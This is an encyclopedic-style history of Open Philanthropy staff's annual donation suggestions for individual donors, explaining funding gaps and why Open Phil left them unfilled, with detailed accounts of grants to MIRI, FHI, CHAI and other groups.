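# Open Philanthropy staff's "Suggestions for Individual Donors" posts

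## How the posts began in 2015 and how a group got onto the list

"Suggestions for Individual Donors" is a series of posts in which staff of Open Philanthropy (Open Phil), a large American grantmaker, name organisations that small donors might support. The posts came out every year from 2015 to 2020 and again from 2023 to 2025. The suggestions cover Open Phil's range of causes, from prison reform to pandemics, and include AI safety groups from 2016 onwards. For most of the series, staff also explained why Open Phil had not fully funded the groups they suggested.

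Open Phil grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends evidence-backed charities, mostly in global health, to individual donors. GiveWell also ran a second project, GiveWell Labs, with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. In August 2014 the partners renamed GiveWell Labs the Open Philanthropy Project. *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* (Karnofsky, 2014) explained that the project was then only a brand and that its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The announcement, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away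 over $4 billion.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy was advising large institutional donors, mainly Good Ventures. But its updates ran on GiveWell's blog, alongside posts for individual donors, and some individuals asked whether Open Phil had found any giving opportunities for them. On December 23, 2015, Open Phil published *Suggestions for Individual Donors from Open Philanthropy Project Staff*. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Phil, had polled the team and collected eight suggestions from five colleagues.

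### Funding gaps and marginal dollars

Suppose a policy institute could use $1 million well next year and has raised $600,000, leaving a funding gap of $400,000. If Open Phil grants the whole $400,000, a further $1,000 from a reader adds little, because the institute can already pay for everything it had planned. If Open Phil grants $250,000, a gap of $150,000 remains and the reader's $1,000 pays for planned work.

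The reader should care about the effect of the marginal dollar, meaning the next one the institute receives. It may do much less good than the average dollar in the budget, because the first $600,000 might pay for the director and the best researchers, and the last $150,000 for a new website. If Open Phil always covers whatever the institute still needs, the reader's $1,000 only makes Open Phil's grant $1,000 smaller, and the benefit goes to whichever group Open Phil funds with the money it saved.

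In GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2015* (2015), Karnofsky wrote that he would have given to some of the groups Open Phil had found if Good Ventures had not already funded them at a suitable level. He gave that month to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bednets, because he found its remaining funding gap more compelling.

### The rule of inclusion and the caveats

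Karnofsky wrote that when Open Phil staff found a funding gap they wanted to fill, they often recommended a single grant to fill all of it, which left little room for other donors. The December list therefore included only groups that staff thought were reasonably strong, that could use more or less any amount from individuals, and whose funding gap Open Phil had for some reason not decided to fill completely. These tended to be larger organisations.

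A group might be missing from the list because staff thought little of it, because they had never looked at it, or because they thought so highly of it that they had covered its whole budget. The list was therefore not a ranking of the groups Open Phil liked best, and readers could not tell from it alone why a group was missing.

Karnofsky added that the entries were reasonable options within a cause rather than outright recommendations, and that the person suggesting a group did not necessarily think it was the best use of money across all causes. He also warned that the reasons given were brief and informal. GiveWell's top charities had long public reviews in time for the holidays, but these groups had none yet, so he did not expect readers to rely on an entry unless they trusted the judgment of the person who wrote it. Readers had little else to go on for the Alliance for Safety and Justice,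 which did not yet have a public website.

These lists are separate from the posts on where staff give their own money. GiveWell had published its post on personal donations about two weeks earlier, and the answers there often differed from the suggestions. Alexander Berger, who led Open Phil's work on US policy, suggested two policy groups in the December list, but about 90% of his own giving went to the Against Malaria Foundation. He wrote that Open Phil had not yet found anything that reliably beat GiveWell's recommendations for individuals. Lewis Bollard, newly in charge of farm animal welfare, planned to give to several groups in his field, including the two he later suggested, but he cautioned that his personal giving did not reflect Open Phil's plans.

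Open Phil later adopted GiveWell's practice of publishing posts about staff members' personal donations. In *Where Open Phil Staff are Making Personal Donations in 2024* (Coefficient Giving, 2024), Melanie Basnak, who worked on grants to groups that promote effective giving, strongly recommended those groups to others but declined to donate to them herself because she worried about mixing her job with her private giving. A staff member's own donation is thus weak evidence of what that person would recommend to a stranger, and vice versa. *Where Coefficient Giving Staff Are Making Personal Donations in 2025* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) stated that its entries came from individuals and did not represent the institution's view.

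### "Why we haven't fully funded it"

Each entry on the December 2015 list answered the same short questions. The staff member described the group under "What is it?", gave reasons for supporting it under "Why I recommend it", and explained the remaining funding gap under "Why we haven't fully funded it". Two more lines covered whether a longer write-up was coming and how to donate. The 2020 post was the first to drop the heading about the gap. The answers varied a good deal in the first year.

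| Group | Suggested by | Why a gap remained |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Safety and Justice (state prison reform) | Chloe Cockburn | Open Phil was limiting its criminal justice grants for the time being; the group would benefit from more donors |
| Bronx Freedom Fund (bail for poor defendants) | Chloe Cockburn | Other grants seemed more pressing and less suited to other donors |
| The Humane League (farm animals) | Lewis Bollard | Decision pending; any grant would cover corporate campaigns only |
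| Humane Society of the United States, farm animal campaign | Lewis Bollard | Decision pending; any grant would cover corporate campaigns only |
| Center for Global Development (think tank on policy towards poor countries) | Alexander Berger | Open Phil planned $1 million a year for three years and did not want the group to depend on it |
| Fed Up (campaign on US monetary policy) | Alexander Berger | Open Phil offered matching money to draw in other funders |
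| Ploughshares Fund (nuclear arms control) | Nick Beckstead | Staff had not looked into how it would use more money; nuclear risk was not a focus |
| UPMC Center for Health Security (epidemics and biological weapons) | Howie Lempel | Staff had not looked into how it would use more money; hiring came before grants |

Cockburn thought a given sum would probably help the Alliance more if it came from an individual than from Open Phil, because it would broaden the group's base of support. Beckstead and Lempel vouched for Ploughshares and the Center for Health Security and their reputations, but they could not say how much an extra donation would help, since nobody had examined what either group would do with more money.

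Cockburn's entry on the Alliance gave the most detailed figures. The group, which wanted to cut imprisonment state by state, was seeking upwards of $10 million for the coming year. Cockburn had recommended $1.75 million, and Tuna was adding $250,000 of her own. Without the temporary limit on criminal justice grants, Cockburn would have recommended $5 million and left the other $5 million or more to other donors. After both contributions, the limit therefore left unfunded roughly $3 million that she thought worth spending. The limit reflected how new the programme was. Cockburn had started only in late August, and Toner (2016), in *Supporting the Launch of the Alliance for Safety and Justice*, described the grant as one of the first large ones in the field since her arrival.

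The limit delayed the $3 million only briefly. Good Ventures' *Alliance for Safety and Justice* dates the first grant to February 2016 and shows that Tuna's gift went to Vote Safe, the Alliance's separate 501(c)(4) arm, which can lobby more. In June 2016, according to Good Ventures, Open Phil gave another $3 million. With Tuna's gift, this brought the total to $5 million, the figure Cockburn had named. Anyone who donated in December to make up for the limit was covering a shortfall that Open Phil closed within six months, though about half of the Alliance's target still had to come from elsewhere.

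Fed Up differed in that Open Phil made its support partly conditional on other people's. The Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive advocacy group, ran the campaign to press the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for looser monetary policy. Berger believed that the humanitarian stakes were very high and that many more funders would take part if they understood this. He wanted others to eventually fund the field, so Open Phil planned to match contributions dollar for dollar over the next year, up to $1 million.

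According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Popular Democracy Fed Up Campaign 2016*, the match was part of Open Phil's third grant to the campaign, which also included $1 million outright. Good Ventures' *Center for Popular Democracy* gives the final amount as $1,429,000. If the extra $429,000 is the match, other funders took up less than half of the offer. Berger had called the case for Fed Up much more complicated and risky than the case for the vast majority of Open Phil's grants, which may help explain why outside money was slow to come.

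Berger worried that the Center for Global Development, a think tank, would become too dependent on Open Phil. The center had told Open Phil that it would ideally take no more than $2 million a year in unrestricted money from any one source, and its largest such funder, the Hewlett Foundation, gave $1.2 million. Open Phil settled on $1 million, a figure Berger admitted was a bit arbitrary. He saw no obvious point at which more money would start to do less good. A funding gap remained because Open Phil preferred not to provide too large a share of the center's income, a concern that came up often in later lists.

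### No AI safety group on the first list

None of the eight groups worked mainly on AI safety, although biosecurity had its own entry. This is surprising because Beckstead wrote in his entry on Ploughshares that Open Phil gave a higher priority to both biosecurity and potential risks from advanced AI than to nuclear weapons. Karnofsky did not explain why AI had no entry.

Open Phil's AI programme was less than a year old. In January 2015 two representatives had attended an AI conference run by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, and soon afterwards Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Open Phil decided to add money to the first round of grants. According to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), its staff later thought they could have spent less time on this decision and more on finding a biosecurity officer.

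That first AI grant filled the round's funding gap by itself, leaving individual donors with nothing obvious to add. Musk's contribution to the round was capped at $6 million, and nearly 300 teams applied. According to Open Philanthropy's account, staff read the applications, concluded that promising ones would go unfunded, and sat in on the review panel's meeting in late June. They then set the grant at $1,186,000, enough for the institute to fund every proposal the panel had judged to be among the strongest.

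By September Open Phil had a contractor studying the field on a trial basis. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky identified the contractor as Daniel Dewey, who had since become a full-time program officer (a staff member who investigates and recommends grants in one cause). Karnofsky made AI a major priority for 2016, although the main aim that year was to prepare for later grants.

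Any link between this early stage and the missing entry is inference, and some of the obvious explanations do not fit well. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief 2015 survey of the field, lists two candidates, each with a budget of about $1 million: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They were small, but so was the Bronx Freedom Fund, which had about $90,000 out in bail at a time. They could probably have used more money, since Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016 that some of the groups working on AI risk had substantial room for more funding. The entries on Ploughshares and the Center for Health Security also show that a staff member could suggest a group without having investigated its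 plans.

More likely, no one was ready to make a suggestion under their own name. Dewey was new, and Lempel, who had reviewed the first round of AI proposals, wrote about biosecurity instead. Open Phil may also have wanted to examine these groups as possible grantees before suggesting them to the public. Karnofsky's May 2016 post somewhat supports this, since he thought it would be easy to do harm in the field while trying to do good, and he wanted a lot of outside advice before any major grant. The next list, in December 2016, included a suggestion to give to MIRI.

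## 2016 and 2017: the case for MIRI, FHI and CHAI

Most of the AI entries from 2016 and 2017 concern three research groups. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned to full-time technical research in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small group at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied how AI and other technologies might end or permanently damage human civilisation. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in August 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

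Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* puts Open Phil's AI grants for 2016 at about $11 million, including $5.56 million to start CHAI, $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), about $2 million to FHI and $500,000 to MIRI. The second list of suggestions, dated December 14, 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Blog Posts*, had two AI entries by Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI. He suggested MIRI, which had received the least of the four, and then FHI. CHAI joined the list a year later.

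### Dewey's reasons for MIRI

In his entry for Open Philanthropy, Dewey took most of his reasons for supporting MIRI from the write-up of its grant and ranked them by importance. The first was that MIRI worked specifically on AI risk and could use more money, and Open Phil knew of very few such groups. He also valued the pessimism of MIRI's staff, who thought catastrophic accidents unusually likely and general safety measures hard to build. He wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard approaches could fail.

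Third, Open Phil might have misjudged MIRI's research. If the work was better than it looked, a donation could do a great deal of good, since conventional funders were unlikely to pay for it. Fourth, Dewey noted that MIRI had done good in the past that Open Phil would have found hard to predict. Fifth, he thought the research might improve now that some staff were turning to machine learning. Only the third and fifth reasons concern the quality of MIRI's research, and both depend on it being, or becoming, better than it seemed.

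He thought no other organisation focused as fully as MIRI on global catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He also thought MIRI was unusually good at pursuing whatever it believed would work best, though he disagreed with its judgment about what that was.

The doubts came from a long review. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI submitted five recent papers or results from its "Agent Foundations" agenda, which covered questions such as how a computer system should reason about itself, or about mathematical claims it lacks the computing power to check. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student split the reviewing. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then met for a day.

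They were left with "strong reservations". They thought MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Phil might fund. One summary of the advisers' discussion equated the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Phil also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put some mainstream researchers off the subject. If so, extra money for MIRI could do some harm as well as good.

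Open Phil acknowledged a weakness in the review. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer conversations, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If so, a lukewarm review could not establish whether it had. Open Phil saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers. Its conclusion about the agenda's potential was tentative.

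### How staff arrived at $500,000

MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had at least $2.4 million in reserve. Its director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3–4 million and two years of reserves, he would not spend additional time fundraising. MIRI would put anything beyond that into prizes for solving open problems, for which it wanted $5 million. Open Philanthropy calculated that $1.5 million a year for two years would close much of the funding gap and pay for four to six more researchers.

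Staff thought they could defend any figure from $0 to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 because it would most accurately signal that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet its full needs. The sum was also close to what they expected to offer strong, though not the strongest, academic groups.

This left a gap of about $1 million a year between the grant and the largest option staff had considered. Unlike with the gaps on the 2015 list, Open Phil had examined what the extra money would buy and doubted that it was worth funding. A reader's $1,000 would probably have added to MIRI's budget without displacing Open Phil's money, since Dewey expected a grant of the same size the next year, but it would have gone toward an expansion that Open Phil had declined to fund.

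Dewey told donors not to treat the grant as decisive evidence. He was still unsure how much support MIRI should get, and he called the grant's size fairly arbitrary. If every donor followed Open Phil, one disputed review would determine most of MIRI's income. He therefore wanted a diverse funding culture in which individuals judged for themselves. That is a lot to ask of a small donor, since Dewey himself was still uncertain after spending 100 hours on the question.

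MIRI (2016) welcomed the grant as its largest to date but told its supporters that it was not a full endorsement. It described the reviews as generally negative and most of the criticisms as reasonable. But it disputed the reviewers' view that two of the papers were unimportant, writing that they had led directly to "logical induction", a newer and still unpublished result on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. MIRI hoped to double its research team again, and its plans assumed that other donors would keep giving at the level of its recent fundraisers.

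### FHI, and Beckstead's case for MIRI

Dewey's case for FHI relied more on its record. He called Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* the best existing analysis of the risk of losing control of very powerful AI. FHI was working with Google DeepMind and had begun to hire and host machine learning researchers, some of whom might go on to leading laboratories. It also had little unrestricted money, and academic grants rarely cover costs like personal assistants and outside contractors. Open Phil was preparing a grant, but Dewey wanted FHI to keep a variety of funders and thought individuals were well placed to help.

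Nick Beckstead, who had led the investigation of the MIRI grant, gave his suggestions at the end of the same Open Philanthropy post. He first advised donors who already knew where to give, and would not change their minds on reflection, to give there. Those who knew someone with better judgment should let that person decide, and those unsure whom to trust should enter a donor lottery.

In a donor lottery, people pool their money, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each person's odds are proportional to the amount they put in. If twenty people contribute $5,000 each, every donor has a one-in-twenty chance of directing $100,000. On average each still directs $5,000, but only the winner has to do the research, and weeks of research can be worthwhile for $100,000 when they wouldn't be for $5,000.

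Among AI organisations, Beckstead ranked MIRI above FHI because he thought it had a larger funding gap. He understood that MIRI knew of at least a couple of promising researchers it could hire on trial if it had more money, while FHI seemed less short of funds. No other AI entry in 2016 or 2017 was as specific about how additional donations would be used.

He also reported that Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two people he trusted greatly on AI risk, had argued to him that the grant should have been larger. Both had connections to MIRI, and he warned that they were not wholly impartial. Other people he trusted were very unenthusiastic about MIRI, and he expected them to be less vocal in public. Christiano's opinion could easily be counted twice, because he was also one of the four advisers whose reviews informed the grant decision. Open Philanthropy had noted that he tended to be the most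 optimistic of them about MIRI. It had also asked for work by newer staff, partly to avoid conflicts over papers Christiano might have written with MIRI.

Beckstead disclosed several ties of his own. He used to work at FHI, which he ranked second. He sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good, and suggested both CEA and 80,000 Hours, a careers service within it. He and one other person also ran a donor-advised fund, which he offered to readers who trusted his judgment.

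Beckstead said he tended to favour larger grants to groups like these than Open Phil's other decision-makers did, and he thought this was a large part of the reason that any funding gaps existed. Readers who gave to MIRI on his advice were therefore taking his side in an internal disagreement, though they could read the case against in the long write-up of the grant.

### MIRI's larger grant in October 2017

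Dewey had expected Open Phil to fund MIRI at the same level in 2017 and to raise or lower its support the year after. Instead, support rose in 2017. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records an October award of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 rate.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a very positive review of logical induction, the result MIRI had cited in answering its critics. Open Phil had also recommended several more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. It was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given the balance of its advisers' opinions.

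Dewey was wrong to forecast that the grant would stay the same size, but his warning about reading too much into the amount holds up well. Open Phil raised it by 150% largely because of one new review and a lower risk of sending the wrong signal, while remaining sceptical of the research overall. The increase also moved Open Phil towards the larger support that Beckstead, Christiano and Shulman had wanted. That does not prove them right about the research, since the same funder was acting on the same kind of evidence.

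With the new grant, individual donations to MIRI could draw in Open Phil's money, whereas usually the danger was that they would replace it. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year, and the increase was conditional on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Phil was open to giving more if MIRI could spend it well and found enough outside money to keep Open Phil's share at half or below.

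### The five AI options of 2017

Dewey opened his 2017 entries with a disclaimer. He spent most of his time on how Open Phil could use its resources, and he thought an individual donor faced a very different question. He then offered five options in Open Philanthropy's third list:

- the Long-Term Future Fund, a regranting fund that Beckstead managed, in which one person chooses grants with many people's donations;
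- academic AI safety research, paid for through a donor lottery;
- FHI;
- CHAI;
- MIRI, for which he referred readers to the 2016 entries and the latest grant write-up.

Dewey's colleagues in other causes still explained, under a separate heading, why they had not fully funded a group. Dewey dropped that heading from all five AI entries, so readers had to work out the funding gaps from the grant pages.

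| Grant | Amount | The group's budget at the time |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, August 2016 | $500,000 for one year | About $2 million a year |
| CHAI, August 2016 | $5,555,550 over five years | $1.5–2 million in the first year if fully funded, later about $7 million |
| FHI, March 2017 | $1,995,425, mostly for reserves | About £1 million a year |
| MIRI, October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | About $2.5 million a year, on a conservative estimate |

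Dewey suggested the lottery because small donors find it hard to make effective grants to universities, whereas a lottery winner would have a larger sum and time to plan. The winner could ask Dewey how to add to projects that Open Phil already supported, such as those at MILA and Stanford. He credited the idea to Shulman. For the MILA project, Open Philanthropy (2017) had already put $1.6 million into work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues and $800,000 into work at McGill University. The 2017 lottery led its winner to do some research, and he published a detailed account of his choices in *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), partly because several of the groups he had chosen still had substantial funding gaps.

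Dewey thought FHI had the best chance of any organisation of producing researchers on AI strategy and governance, but he had no detailed model of how additional funding would help it do so. FHI's activities changed a lot from year to year, and most of its expected impact was indirect and far in the future. It had just received $1,995,425, and Open Phil was evaluating another large grant. Dewey still thought it reasonable to expect that more money would help FHI do more and better work.

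The details of that grant weaken the case for a small donation. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected FHI to use £1 million of it to raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, more than a year's spending. This did much to fix the shortage of flexible money that Dewey had described in 2016. Open Philanthropy also thought that much of FHI's most valuable work came from Bostrom, whose research was already funded and who gave junior staff fairly little guidance. The benefits of extra money might therefore grow much more slowly than the money itself.

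Part of the next large grant, which Open Philanthropy lists at $12,250,810 after later revisions, went to the research Dewey had hoped individuals would support. Open Philanthropy said the largest parts of the grant were for a training programme and for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity and in FHI's Governance of AI program.

Dewey had firmer evidence of CHAI's progress. NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted CHAI's paper *Inverse Reward Design* for an oral presentation. The paper proposed that an AI system should treat the goal its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted, since they may have failed to foresee some situations. Mainstream researchers had received it at least as well as any other AI safety paper Dewey knew of. CHAI's researchers also reported that many applicants to Berkeley's AI doctoral programme now mentioned safety as a possible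 research focus.

Both facts match the hopes Open Philanthropy described in its write-up of the first CHAI grant, that the centre would draw researchers into AI safety and secure the subject's place within machine learning. The write-up also gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its advisers. The NIPS paper supports the prediction about reputation. The applicants are weaker evidence, because CHAI itself reported them and interest in AI safety was also growing for other reasons, including Bostrom's book.

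Dewey did not discuss what CHAI would do with more money, but it clearly had room for more. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, below even the first-year budget Russell had in mind, and Open Phil knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial support soon. CHAI had the same funding gap in December 2016, and that year's post did not explain why it left CHAI out. Open Phil's later grants are consistent with Dewey's good opinion of CHAI. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, about twice the earlier annual rate.

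### Beckstead's new ranking

In 2017 Beckstead no longer preferred MIRI to FHI, because he saw fewer differences in their room for more funding. MIRI had received a new grant only weeks earlier, which would explain the change, though he did not give it as the reason. He now ranked both groups above CEA and 80,000 Hours, whereas in 2016 he had put all four in his first tier.

In the 2017 post, he was not fully sure what had changed his mind. He had become more impressed with the records of MIRI and FHI, including their ability to attract talented people, and some friends had reached similar conclusions. He also thought that a shortage of funds was holding AI safety back less than before, so the money that effective altruism groups could raise for it mattered less. This favors giving to AI safety directly over giving to groups that raise money for it, but it also weakens the case for an individual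 to give to either.

### Testing the advice to defer to a fund

Dewey gave his own long-term donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. He argued that money went further when someone with time and experience could give it in larger amounts, talk to grantees and help develop new projects. He trusted Beckstead's judgment and told readers that Beckstead also worked at Open Phil. But this advice fits poorly with Dewey's call a year earlier for diverse funding and independent judgment, since it returned the choice to a member of Open Phil's staff.

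The first complaint was that the fund paid out too slowly. Henry Stanley's *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* (2018) reported in January that the fund was holding $348,167. According to one comment on the post, this was 95% of everything the fund had ever received, and another comment confirmed that the money was held in cash. In April, Stanley's *How to improve EA Funds* (2018) added that effective altruist organisations valued a donation in a year's time 12% less than one today. At that rate, a year's delay would cost the recipients the equivalent of about $42,000.

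CEA, which ran the fund, replied that summer in *EA Funds* (2018). It admitted that it had given the funds' platform a lower priority earlier in the year and regretted not saying so openly. It also announced that Beckstead was stepping down. Beckstead explained that he had expected to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but couldn't make through Open Phil, without it taking much extra time. He found fewer of these than expected, partly because Open Phil's own giving in the area grew quickly. He also thought extra hours were better used on his main job, whereas Dewey's argument had depended on the manager having time to spare.

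Beckstead paid out the remaining money in August 2018. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) lists four grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, about $917,000 in all:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIRI | $488,994 |
| Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills | $174,021 |
| CEA | $162,537 |
| 80,000 Hours | $91,450 |

All four were established groups, and Beckstead referred readers to Open Phil's write-ups for his opinion of each. He left out university groups, including FHI and CHAI, because he wanted grantees to spend the money on saving staff time and thought university rules would make that harder. He suggested spending it on things like better electronics and childcare, since the groups' work was "otherwise much less funding constrained than it used to be".

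About 53% of the payout thus went to MIRI, which donors who had picked the fund from Dewey's AI list could have supported directly eight months earlier. Nearly 28% went to CEA and 80,000 Hours. Beckstead had disclosed in the 2017 post that he sat on CEA's board. MIRI was also less short of money than in 2016. MIRI (2018) announced the grant alongside $1.02 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor, the second gift of that size in two years.

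The fund let Beckstead bypass the internal debate he had described in 2016. In his statement to CEA, he wrote that he had mainly wanted to make his grants in these areas larger while at Open Phil, but had been unable to. This was a large part of why he made his final choices. Donors who agreed with him about grant sizes got what they wanted, though late, while those who hoped he would find new projects did not.

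After this, CEA made more modest claims about the funds. It had expected managers from Open Phil and GiveWell to easily find good grants that their employers would not make, but accepted that this had not always happened. It also thought it quite plausible that donors who knew the field well could do better on their own, especially with early-stage projects. Beckstead wanted successors who could not make most of their grants through another funder, and CEA planned to try a committee.

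## 2018 to 2020: fewer AI suggestions and fuller reasons for leaving gaps

Open Philanthropy's 2018 list had no AI section, a year after Dewey gave donors five AI options. It covered prison reform, farm animals, global development and refugees, and ended with general advice from Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Phil researcher. The three fields he understood best were AI safety, building the effective altruism community, and improving how institutions make decisions. He wrote that several of the best opportunities he had seen in these fields in earlier years now had less room for more funding, partly because Open Phil had funded them.

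Muehlhauser did not name these groups, but he said he divided his own money between regranting funds, the donor lottery and small one-off gifts. His example of a gift was a new laptop for a promising person who was low on savings while moving to a higher-impact career. He would already know the person well, and explaining the case to another funder would take time worth more than the laptop. The reasoning is sound, but it only helps donors who know such people, so most readers were left with the funds and the lottery.

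He was confident that better opportunities for individual donors existed, but he mostly lacked the time to find and check them. He hoped the supply of trained grant investigators would eventually catch up with the supply of money. The missing AI section is therefore only weak evidence that AI safety groups had run out of good uses for donations.

### The committee's entry in 2019

AI groups returned in the 2019 list, which Gertler (2019) shared on the Effective Altruism Forum on December 26. They were part of a joint entry that Claire Zabel of Open Phil wrote on behalf of its Committee for Effective Altruism Support. The entry covered six groups: 80,000 Hours, CEA, FHI, MIRI, the Global Priorities Institute (which does philosophy and economics research at Oxford), and Ought (a nonprofit lab that studied how machine learning could help people reason). It did not include CHAI, which Dewey had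 suggested in 2017.

The committee set the size of Open Phil's grants to these groups. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, it consisted of staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read material from the groups, met to discuss it, and each proposed how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some for later. Open Phil averaged the proposals to set the final grant amounts.

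Averaging lets a single enthusiastic member increase the size of a grant. Suppose that four of five members would give a group $1 million and the fifth would give it $6 million. A majority vote would result in $1 million, but the average is $2 million. Open Phil chose averaging to preserve room for individual judgment.

Open Phil said it needed a committee because it had found it hard to decide how large these grants should be and did not think it was giving the groups as much oversight and vetting as it ideally would. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated the groups. Karnofsky wrote in the introduction to the 2019 list that Open Phil no longer published all potentially relevant relationships, so readers had less help than before in judging the advice. Two years earlier, Beckstead's entries had disclosed his ties to FHI and CEA.

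The committee thought 80,000 Hours, CEA and FHI were reasonable choices for anyone persuaded by the case for longtermist effective altruism, which gives priority to effects on the long-term future. Zabel called MIRI and Ought "fairly compelling donation opportunities" for donors who also found the case for reducing risks from transformative AI plausible and thought the group's specific approach was worth supporting.

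Open Phil's advisers had mostly been sceptical of the second premise in MIRI's case. By 2019, outsiders would have found that premise harder to check, because most of MIRI's current work was not public (MIRI 2019). MIRI's director, Soares, reported steady progress but said it had been slower than he expected. The entry thus left the hardest part of the decision to readers who could see little of the research.

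### Zabel's reasons for leaving a gap

Zabel also gave the series' fullest explanation so far of why Open Phil did not fully fund these groups. The committee believed that other donors were interested in the groups and fairly well placed to evaluate them, so the groups could realistically raise money elsewhere. In such cases, Open Phil generally preferred not to provide too much of a group's budget. Zabel called this preference a heuristic without a single easy explanation and listed several considerations behind it.

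One reason for leaving gaps was to avoid making groups too dependent on Open Phil. If a group relied on Open Phil for most of its income, Open Phil's opinion of it would matter more than the time spent forming that opinion could justify. Open Phil would also find it harder to withdraw if it became less enthusiastic, since the group might have no other funder.

Open Phil also did not want its interest in a group to discourage others from giving. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* had described this problem using two imaginary donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they have reason to give nothing, so neither has an incentive to be honest about their plans. In a 2015 post on giving now or later, GiveWell expected that considering other donors' incentives would often mean leaving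 part of a gap unfilled.

Zabel's next point was that several funders are likely to notice different things about a group. They will do so only if each looks into the group for themselves. If donors give to MIRI because Open Phil does, and wrongly assume that Open Phil has studied MIRI in depth, MIRI has many funders but only one evaluation. Open Phil's remark about donors overestimating how thoroughly it investigates suggests this was a real danger.

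The last reason was that many of the six were growing quickly, and funding them fully without encouraging them to find other funders might substantially reduce what Open Phil had left for other longtermist grants.

Zabel's reasons don't imply that a further donation would do little good. Most of them would apply even to a group that the committee admired, whereas in 2016 Open Phil left part of MIRI's funding gap open because it doubted the research. The concerns about dependence suggest that a dollar from an individual might help a group slightly more than another dollar from Open Phil. The concern about cost doesn't make either dollar more useful to the group.

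Zabel added that there was no hard rule. Open Phil would sometimes provide the overwhelming majority of a group's support, for example when:

- it was highly confident in the group, or in its own ability to assess the group's progress;
- it was highly confident that it could stop funding the group if it lost enthusiasm;
- the group was fairly new and the grant fairly small, and Open Phil hoped that it would attract more support later;
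- the group had no other realistic source of money.

### How large a share was too large

Several entries in the lists gave a figure for Open Phil's share of a group's budget. The earliest appeared in the 2016 post, in which Beckstead wrote that Open Phil would not want to provide more than half of 80,000 Hours' funding.

| List | Group | Open Phil's share | Reason for not giving more |
|---|---|---|---|
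| 2016 | 80,000 Hours | 50% at most | Coordination with other donors; dependence |
| 2016 | Compassion in World Farming USA (farm animals) | Roughly half | The public support test; not wanting to be the overwhelming funder |
| 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | About 75% | The center would be stronger with more funders |
| 2018 | National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls | More than 50% | Dependence |
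| 2018 | Texas Organizing Project | More than 50% of its criminal justice budget | Dependence |

The public support test is a US tax rule that helps determine whether a charity is a public charity or a private foundation. Private foundations face stricter regulation, and many of their donors get smaller tax deductions. Under the most common version of the test, at least a third of a charity's support over five years should come from the public or from government. A gift from one person or private foundation counts towards that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support.

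Suppose a charity raises $10 million over five years, $7 million from one private foundation and $3 million from thousands of small donors. Only $200,000 of the foundation's money counts as public support, so the total is $3.2 million, or 32%, just short of the required one-third. The charity may still qualify on other evidence if the figure is at least 10%. If the foundation gives $5 million and small donors give the rest, the figure is 52%. Since the rule lets one foundation supply about two-thirds of a charity's income, though less if the rest comes from a few other large donors, Open Phil's reluctance to go beyond half was mostly its own choice.

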